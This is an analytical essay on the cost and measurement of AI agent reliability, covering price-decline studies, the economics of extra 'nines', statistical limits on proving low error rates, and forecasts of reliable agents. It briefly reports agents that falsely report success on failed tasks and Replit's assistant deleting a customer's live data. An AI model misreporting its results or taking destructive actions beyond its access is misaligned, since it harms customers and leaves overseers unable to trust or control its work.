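Waiting costs little only if prices keep falling, and researchers disagree about how fast they are falling. The November 2026 revision of *The Price of Intelligence* estimates a much slower decline than Gundlach and colleagues do. Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. His data don't establish any fall in the price per completed task, and his estimates differ on whether it fell or rose. The first version, released in August, reported a fall per task, but he withdrew that finding.

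Epoch AI's figure is higher than either. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Epoch AI researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five maths, science and games benchmarks. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

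| Study | What it follows | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to a given score, since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given score, among models that improved on score or price, 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, per token | All models with a capability score, 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, per task | A smaller set of models, 2025–2026 | none established |

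Much of the disagreement comes from which models each study covers. Epoch AI's figure applies to a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that such a buyer would ignore. His per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be cheapest at some level, and they rely on token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026. He acknowledges that these data can't be used to test Epoch AI's result.

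An airline would fall somewhere between these buyers. Each new model makes its own mistakes, so the airline has to retest an agent before switching models, and the savings have to cover the cost of retesting. It may well keep an older, more expensive model whose failures it already understands.

Zhu also found a problem that affects any estimate of the price of a nine, because such an estimate depends on how far apart the models are, not just on their ranking. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had trained on the questions. Leaving out the six barely changed the ranking, but it changed the distances between models enough to reduce the annual price fall from between 40% and 59%, depending on the statistical method, to about 30%.

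Prices also fall unevenly. Pplware reports that, in Epoch AI's data, the price for a given score drops by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches that score, but by only 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

Running an agent five times and taking a vote costs five times as much as running it once. If prices fall 13-fold a year, five runs will cost what one does now in about seven and a half months. At Zhu's rate, that will take more than three years. Toby Ord has argued that spending on longer answers is a lasting burden because the customer pays for it at every use. Epoch AI replies that the burden may not last, since the price of a given capability falls quickly. Ord's concern is more serious if prices fall at Zhu's slower rate.

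### A product in use

None of this evidence comes from AI agents doing real work. To measure what it costs to reduce their errors, we would need the error rate of each version of a product, measured the same way, and the amount the developer spent on it. Companies have little reason to publish such records, and Waymo's crash data don't include engineering costs.

The Decoder reports that a LinkedIn team had 80% of a product built on language models working in the first month, then needed another four months to reach 95%. The team said each further percentage point was hard to gain, even with the most advanced models. Asking a model to reason step by step improved the answers but made them slower and more expensive.

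If we treat these percentages as success rates, the failure rate fell from 20% to 5%, or by 0.6 of a nine, in four months. At the same pace, reaching 99% would take about another five months. If we also count the first month's work, total effort grew fivefold while failures fell fourfold. A power law fitted to those figures has an α of about 0.86, and reaching 99% would take another 27 months. LinkedIn's two figures fit either forecast, but the first month probably doesn't belong on the same curve, since the team began with a model that someone else had spent years developing.

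A LinkedIn manager told CIO Dive that the 80% was a share of the experience the team was aiming for, so the percentages aren't really success rates. He added that the evaluation criteria "grew and grew" because they were hard to write down, so the team may have judged later work by a stricter standard. LinkedIn was also describing its own product, and a story about overcoming difficulties reflects well on its engineers.

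### How many nines to buy

Even without knowing the cost law for certain, a company has to decide when to stop. Suppose an agent will handle 10 million tasks over its working life, each failure costs $100, and each nine costs $1 million. The total cost is

$1 million × log₁₀(1/ε) + 10 million × $100 × ε

The first term is the price of reliability and the second is the damage from failures. The total is lowest where a little more reliability would cost exactly as much as it saved. Setting the derivative to zero gives

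ε = $1 million / ($1 billion × ln 10) ≈ 0.00043

or about 0.04%, which is 3.4 nines.

| Failure rate | Cost of reliability | Cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| 0.1% | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| 0.043% | $3.36 million | $0.43 million | $3.80 million |
| 0.01% | $4 million | $0.1 million | $4.1 million |
| 0.001% | $5 million | $0.01 million | $5.01 million |

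Buying too little reliability costs a company more than buying too much. Stopping one or two nines short of the best point costs millions, while buying one nine too many wastes less than the price of that nine. A company that is unsure of its failure costs should therefore lean towards more reliability, provided that each additional nine costs the same as the last.

If they don't, the answer changes a lot. In the next table, the first nine still costs $1 million and the other assumptions are the same.

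| Cost law | Best failure rate | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost per nine | 0.043% | $3.8 million | $0.38 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 1% | $20 million | $2.00 |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 2.7% | $41 million | $4.07 |

When α is 0.5, the sensible choice is an agent that fails 270,000 times. If a completed task is worth $3 to the company, the company should release the agent under the first two laws and abandon the project under the third.

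The gap widens when failures cost more. If each failure cost $10,000 instead of $100, the company would buy two more nines at a constant price per nine, and its total cost would rise by only $2 million. With α = 1, it would buy one more nine, and its total cost would rise from $20 million to $200 million.

A floor on the error rate calls for spending on checks rather than on the model. Suppose 0.5% of tasks will fail whatever the engineers do to the model. These failures will cost at least $5 million, so the company would gain by paying up to 50 cents per task for a check that caught all of them. Having a person check every task will seldom be that cheap. If the agent could pick out the riskiest 5% of tasks, and these included every failure, the company could spend up to $10 checking each of those tasks.

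Some ways of gaining a nine cost money once, while others, such as voting, cost money on every task. At one cent per run, the two or three extra runs per task that gain a nine would cost $200,000 to $300,000 over 10 million tasks, well under the $1 million that engineers would charge in this example. Over 100 million tasks, the extra runs would cost $2 million to $3 million, and the engineers would be cheaper.

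Google's engineers suggest another reason to stop lowering an error rate. Someone with a 99% reliable phone can't tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. They found that internet providers typically fail on between 0.01% and 1% of requests, which hides any smaller error rate in the service itself. This reasoning holds for a web page that fails to load, because the user blames the connection and tries again, but it holds less well for agents. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, a bad connection doesn't hide the mistake, and the money is still lost.

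The $100 cost per failure is also harder to estimate than the other figures in the calculation, and it depends on who bears the loss. If a botched booking does $100 of harm but the airline pays only $20 in compensation, the airline minimizes its own costs at a failure rate of 0.22% instead of 0.043%. That would mean about 17,000 more failures, with customers bearing most of the loss.

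## How a very low error rate can be shown

A company that has chosen a target for its agent still has to find out whether the agent meets it. Each extra nine makes this harder, because a better agent produces fewer failures to count.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent attempts N independent tasks and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

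(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

If a system passes N tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/N, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean run. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication still can't rule out, at that confidence level, a risk just under 3%.

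| Success rate | Clean tasks needed to show it | Tasks needed if one fails | Tasks needed to measure the failure rate to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1 million |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 10 million |

An agent that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail the test, because with a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a failure. That chance rises to 22% at half the failure rate and 74% at a tenth of it. A developer who wants a good chance of proving five nines this way therefore needs an agent with about six nines.

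The last column is for measuring the failure rate itself, not just showing that it is below some limit. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes ten million trials. That many trials would produce about 100 failures, and a count of that size typically varies by its square root, 10. One standard error covers only about two-thirds of cases, so getting within a tenth of the true rate with 95% confidence takes about 38 million trials.

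These numbers are large but may be feasible for an agent. At one cent per run, 300,000 runs cost $3,000. If a person has to check each result at a dollar per check, the checking adds $300,000.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeating a small set of tasks doesn't make them independent. Running 300 tasks 1,000 times each gives 300,000 runs but only 300 different tasks. Even if every run succeeds, the rule of three still allows for the agent to always fail on 1% of all tasks.

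### Miles and flying hours

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States. The table shows how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

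| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better than people, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed, though it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't use test driving to establish a car's safety in terms of deaths before release.

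Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are enough for a useful comparison of injuries, but at 50 million miles a quarter, its fleet would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles. Waymo also drove nearly all of the 271.3 million miles after opening the service to the public, so they could not inform the decision to open it.

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is even harder to test. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a failure. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years, and they note that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

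They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to plot the falling failure rate as engineers fix each bug, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other way is to run several separately written programs and take a vote. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together less than once in a billion hours. If they share a weakness, they might instead fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably not reveal this, and engineers who took the lack of joint failures as proof of independence would claim a failure rate about 300 times too low. A developer who relies on voting agents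 therefore has to test the whole system, which takes as many trials as testing a single agent with the same failure rate.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion by considering what a reasonable observer should believe after a test with no failures. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. To expect a billion hours of safe operation, that person would first have to see the program run safely for a billion hours. A shorter test can support the claim only if the observer already had strong grounds for believing it.

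Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A system that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, could meet the aviation target after about 1.3 years of testing. They considered this irrelevant to flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Many office agents are closer to the exception. If an agent approves a few invoices an hour, its owner can test it on years of invoices in a day by running enough copies, which cost far less than copies of an aircraft's computer. Five nines per task is also a much easier target than one failure in a billion hours.

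### What aviation and nuclear power do instead

Aviation regulators still need some basis for approving an aircraft. The software standard that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, DO-178B, sets no numerical limit on software errors, because its writers didn't trust the available methods of estimating them. Developers must instead follow good practices and document their work. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this approach requires a very low failure rate but accepts evidence that can't establish it. Good practice probably improves software, but nobody had measured by how much.

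The British nuclear industry's guidelines in the early 1990s, by contrast, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that required better protection had to add a separate safety mechanism, so designers asked no more of the software than they could show. Requirements have risen since then. *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a proposed British reactor whose protection system was supposed to fail at most once in a billion times it was needed, a hundred times less often than the one at the earlier Sizewell B plant.

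Engineers in both industries also try to make systems easier to assess by keeping the safety-critical part small and separate, and by changing a trusted design a little at a time. Neither practice works well for a language model, because its behaviours are hard to separate, but the software around it can still follow both.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini deny ever proposing a fixed limit on what a tester can show, which they say depends on the system and the available evidence. They note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but add that these tests shift the doubt to whether the test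 software and its answer key can be trusted.

### Faults in the tests

Flawed tasks are a serious problem in tests of AI agents, because a tester can't measure a failure rate of 0.001% with a test that is wrong thousands of times as often. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, and checkers found flaws in 24 of them, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. In a July 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing and extending real software, are broken.

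Correcting a test's errors helps, but the test may still be too small to show a very low error rate. Kim and colleagues cite work by Vendrow and colleagues, who corrected the answers in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, still failed about 0.1% of them, or one or two of the roughly 1,300 test questions. A single failure in 1,300 is compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.002% and 0.4%. A current model might well get every question right, but by the rule of three, a perfect score would show only that its failure rate is below 0.23%.

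Faulty answer keys particularly distort measurements of confidence. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that an agent that solves a task and is sure of its answer will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When the Princeton group removed the flawed τ-bench tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

How much a fault in the checking program matters also depends on whether it rejects good results or accepts bad ones. Suppose the program wrongly rejects one good result in 10,000. In 300,000 trials it would report about 30 false failures, which a person could review in an afternoon. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of bad result, nobody has a reason to look, and no number of clean trials will reveal the problem. Reviewing only the reported failures therefore removes the errors that count against the agent but leaves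 those in its favour.

### Unfamiliar tasks and new versions

A measured failure rate also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. Suppose an airline's test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real ones, and the agent gets one in a hundred of those wrong. These failures alone would occur once in 10,000 requests, so the agent could pass a test for five nines and then fail ten times as often as the target allows. Waymo's cars similarly had a good record on city streets but were not prepared for freeway construction zones.

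Even if a test matched real use perfectly, the match would be temporary, because developers replace models often. Littlewood and Strigini considered the much smaller change of fixing one fault in a program. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair to be as confident as before. Replacing the whole model gives them even less reason to rely on the old record.

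An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month would take two and a half years to complete 300,000 tasks without a failure. If its model changes every six months, each version handles only 60,000 tasks, so real use cannot show that a version's failure rate is below 0.005%, even if none of those tasks fails.

The developer's past success is weak evidence about the next version. If a method has worked n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer with no other information. If ten versions in a row have met a target, the chance that the eleventh will is 11/12, or about 92%. That is useful for an ordinary product but far too low for one where missing the target would be a disaster.

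Automated tests don't lose their value in the same way, because the developer can rerun them on each new version for the same few thousand dollars. But if engineers fix the failures the tests reveal and then rerun the same tests, the agent will pass them more often than it succeeds on new tasks. A fair measurement needs tasks that nobody used to improve the agent.

### How far the remedies reach

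A tester can reduce the number of trials by searching where failures are likely, as the Carnegie Mellon group did in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. The group's largest saving would cut ten million trials to about 64,000, but a more typical one would still leave several million. The group left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to find within its budget, and it reports precise estimates for error rates between about 0.1% and 0.01%. Its experiments therefore support the method at three or four nines, not the five in the title. The method also can't estimate failures on kinds of requests that the tester didn't include.

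Monitoring an agent after release solves the problem of unrealistic tests, since the tasks are real. An airline with a million requests a month would collect 300,000 in about nine days. But an agent that fails may report success, so the airline would have to check a random sample by hand. At a dollar a record, that would cost about $3,000 to show three nines and $300,000 to show five, and the airline would have to repeat the check after each new model. Most companies can therefore establish three nines, or perhaps four, by careful monitoring.

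Monitoring also exposes customers to the failures that provide the evidence. A staged release limits this exposure by starting with few customers and adding more as the clean record grows. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of no prior opinion, an agent that has completed N tasks without a failure has an N/(N + M) chance of completing M more without one. After 3,000 clean tasks, the chance of reaching 300,000 without a failure is 1%, whether the company expands in one step or in fifty.

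The stages change how much harm follows the first failure. If the company takes a week to notice that something is wrong, the agent will have handled 7,000 more tasks at 1,000 a day, or 700,000 more at 100,000 a day. Staging therefore works well for failures that each do little harm, such as a botched booking, but gives little protection if the first failure could be a catastrophe. Kalra and Paddock recommended driverless-car pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

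For some kinds of failure, reasoning from a system's structure can show a lower error rate than counting failures can. Suppose an agent tries to issue a refund above its limit once in 1,000 tasks, and a short, separate program blocks such refunds. The engineers can't just multiply the failure rates of the agent and the program, since both might fail on the same strange request. But a short program may have no faults, and whether it has one is settled before any request arrives, so it can't depend on which requests confuse the agent. If the engineers are 99% sure that the program is faultless, the chance of an excessive refund on any task is at most 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite work by Littlewood and John Rushby on systems of this kind.

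That figure depends on the 99% being justified, and if the program has a fault, excessive refunds could be as common as one in 1,000. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are extremely improbable have often been wrong. A mathematical proof can raise confidence in a short program, but it applies to a formal description that may omit something about the real payment system. The argument also covers only what the program can check, and a program that enforces a refund limit can't check whether the customer was owed a refund.

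## How long experts expect reliable agents to take

Forecasters predicting when agents will be reliable rarely set the bar as high as two nines (99%). Some ask when an agent could do an employee's job and name no success rate, while those who name one usually choose 80%. Their dates range from 2028 to 2050, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they define "reliable".

### An agent worth hiring

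Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that agents would need about a decade of work. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern a company would hire, and he said nobody used agents that way yet because "they just don't work." He said they lacked intelligence, couldn't operate a computer well and couldn't remember what someone had told them. An agent that made no mistakes on well-specified tasks would still fall short of this standard if it had to be told how to do the job again each day.

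Andrej Karpathy said his estimate of a decade for reliable agents came from intuition, built over about 15 years of watching other people's predictions succeed or fail, rather than from a calculation based on the march of nines. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, and averaging it out "just feels like a decade to me." According to Fortune (2025), he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions.

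The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the "year of agents" a day before he commented on Karpathy's interview with Patel. He noticed that he and Karpathy meant different things by "agent". Willison agreed that agents able to replace people wouldn't arrive in 2025, but said that coding agents, which run tools in a loop, were already here. Karpathy had found coding agents unhelpful on his project nanochat, whose code was unlike most code on the internet, though he thought they were very good at routine code.

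Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he went from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to leaving 80% of it to agents in December. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since," though with "a number of asterisks."

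One of those asterisks is that the agents need supervision. In January he advised anyone with code that matters to watch them "like a hawk", because they made subtle conceptual errors, such as adopting a wrong assumption and building on it without checking. So his reversal applied to agents supervised by an expert, not to the agents in the ten-year forecast, which would be closer to colleagues.

Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026), so he now has an interest in how people see its products. In a post that October, described in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he wrote that the most advanced systems can finish in weeks work that might have taken very experienced professionals years. He added that people struggle to review the output of thousands of agents, and that most professionals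 still see only a modest benefit. The article gives no new date for when an agent will be worth hiring.

### Eight hours at 80%

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median AI expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

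An 80% success rate is a low standard for working alone, since an employee who botched one day's work in five would need close supervision. Even so, the experts' date implies a marked slowdown. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would pass eight hours in about September 2027.

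The two answers may conflict less than they seem to. They are medians from separate questions, and a set of tasks lasting eight hours or more includes some much longer than eight hours. Some panelists may also have doubted that anyone could measure the result. Under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 53 hours, far longer than METR can measure reliably.

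The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of economically important tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts disagree widely about AI timelines, and the median expert is also uncertain, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

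The same panel expects a software agent that succeeds four times in five two decades before a system that beats good professionals at nearly everything. The AI employee that Karpathy expects around 2035 falls between the two in both difficulty and date.

### An automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts the arrival of an "automated coder". By its definition, this happens when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company will face that choice, so nobody could settle a dispute over whether the automated coder had arrived. A member of the project accepted the criticism but said every alternative they had considered seemed worse.

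In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so partly because evidence led them to shorten their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland).

Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These are years of working time, roughly 2,000 hours each.

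Lifland's requirement is 125 years and Kokotajlo's is 1. Explaining the gap in a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland said that they count shared work differently, such as a task that takes a team of 125 engineers a year, and that Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder doesn't need as high a success rate. With Lifland's doubling time, raising Kokotajlo's requirement to 125 years in the group's model moves the date from October 2028 to December 2029.

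In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter. It also stopped relying only on time horizons, partly because it couldn't tell which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. At that rate, the amount above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, by the spring of 2028.

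Uplift reflects reliability indirectly, because an engineer who has to check and repair an agent's work saves less time by using it. But surveys of how much faster engineers feel they work are a weaker measurement than METR's tests. The group's dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

### What the companies expect

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) traces this target to October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman also promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026.

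OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline. It defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed.

The definition also doesn't require the agents to succeed unaided. Gear Live (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks, and reports that a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intern who needs this help can still be useful. A researcher working with little supervision would need to succeed without most of it, and OpenAI has given itself 18 months to build one.

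Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees in July that agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected* reports. Paul and Rozen's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* reports that he also acknowledged shortcomings in a company restructuring, so his disappointment may reflect Meta's own difficulties more than the state of agents in general. He was also speaking about acceleration, so agents could still have been improving steadily.

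### From a reliability requirement to a delay

If time horizons keep growing at a steady rate, a stricter success rate means a later date, and we can calculate how much later. Suppose a model completes tasks of length t half the time. To complete them at a higher success rate s, a later model needs a longer 50% horizon, h. Under the Weibull curve with shape k,

h = t × (ln 0.5 / ln s)^(1/k)

If the horizon doubles every D months, the delay is D times the number of doublings between t and h:

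delay = (D / k) × log₂(ln 0.5 / ln s)

Suppose the length of task that agents complete half the time doubles every four months. If the chance of failure at each moment is constant during a task (k = 1), that length must grow about 69-fold, the ratio of ln 0.5 to ln 0.99, before agents can complete tasks of the original length 99% of the time. That takes 6.1 doublings, so 99% reliability arrives about 24 months after 50%. If the chance of failure falls as the task goes on (k = 0.6), the delay is about 41 months.

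| Success rate wanted | Delay, constant hazard | Delay, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 18 months |
| 99% | 2 years | 3.4 years |
| 99.9% | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. On these assumptions, a model that completes 12-hour tasks 99% of the time would arrive in early 2028 under constant hazard or in mid-2029 under the Weibull curve. Models would reach 99% on longer tasks later, because they first have to reach 50% on them.

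The delay depends on the doubling time as well as the hazard curve. If the doubling time went back to seven months, METR's earlier estimate, the delay for 99% reliability would be 3.6 years under constant hazard and 5.9 years under the Weibull curve.

The calculation also assumes that k stays the same as models improve, so that horizons at every success rate grow in proportion. That may not hold, because in OpenAI's data on its researchers' own tasks, the implied 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon grew. If that continued, models would finish longer and longer tasks half the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A floor on the error rate would have a similar effect.

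Engineering around the model can shorten the wait, which is longest for work that has no separate check for failures. Going from 90% to 99% takes 14 months under constant hazard and 23 under the Weibull curve. A company could make that gain now if it had a separate check that caught nine in ten failures and people to deal with the cases it caught.

### Where the forecasters disagree

The same curves can put the forecasts on a common scale by converting each requirement into the length of task the agent would complete 99% of the time.

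| Forecaster | Requirement | Median date | 99% horizon, constant hazard | 99% horizon, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80% at 8 hours | 2028 | 22 minutes | 3 minutes |
| AI experts | 80% at 8 hours | 2030 | 22 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Kokotajlo, April | 80% at 1 year | mid-2028 | 90 hours | 11 hours |
| Lifland, April | 80% at 125 years | mid-2030 | 5.6 years | 9 months |

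The last two columns extend the curves far beyond any data, so they are useful only for comparing the requirements. They show that much of the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland comes from how reliable each thinks an automated coder has to be. On the Weibull curve, Lifland's requirement of 125 years at 80% is equivalent to about 99% success on one-year tasks, while Kokotajlo requires only 80% on those tasks. In the group's model, that difference accounts for 14 of the 18 months between their dates, and the doubling time accounts for the other four. Lifland adds that their final forecasts also differ because Kokotajlo has a stronger intuition that coding agents are close to becoming automated coders.

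Kokotajlo expects 80% success on tasks 250 times as long as those in the forecast by the institute's experts, and he expects it about two years earlier. Different definitions can't explain this gap, so he and the experts must disagree about how fast agents will improve.

One reason is that progress can speed up in the AI Futures model. A 125-fold increase in the requirement is about seven doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at Lifland's rate of one every 4.5 months. In the model, they take 14 months, an average of two months each. Kokotajlo's requirement is close to 99% success on 12-hour tasks under the Weibull curve, and a steady four-month doubling would reach that in mid-2029, a year after his date. Without acceleration, his forecast would therefore be at least a year later.

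The other large disagreement is over how well success on tidy tasks predicts success in ordinary work. Wiblin (2026) counts the nature of the gap between the two among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He describes attempts to measure the gap with vending-machine simulators and with a real café and shop, where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

People's impressions of agents also depend on what they have tried. In autumn 2026, Ball wrote in *Joy & Curiosity #105* that some people have barely used the latest models and conclude that agents can't write code. At Amp, where he works, an agent releases software to customers, reads the logs and grants credits. It can do everything he can except write to the database. Ball is enthusiastic about agents, but his company has still withheld this kind of access, which Replit's assistant used to delete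 a customer's live data.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of measured progress have recently been too cautious. On 8 May 2026, while the institute's survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the forecasts of experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours).

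People who follow the field closely made the same mistake. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting, published predictions for the year in mid-January, and by early March its prediction for the 50% horizon was clearly too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author had expected the 50% horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he thinks the true ratio could be well over 100.

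Forecasts about agents' place in working life have done worse, and have mostly been too optimistic. Greg Brockman of OpenAI declared 2025 the year of agents, which Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, called premature at the least, though defensible for coding alone. The AI Futures Project estimated in April 2026 that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Zuckerberg's expectations for Meta were also too optimistic. Altman's forecast of a research intern is an exception, although OpenAI set the criteria and judged for itself whether it had met them.

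This collection of forecasts is small and uneven, and people are more likely to publicise a forecast that failed in an interesting way. The cautious forecasts also failed on tests where 50% or 80% success was enough. A forecaster who moves the date for 99% success forward by the same amount assumes that the dates for all success rates shift together, but results on OpenAI's own research tasks call that into question.
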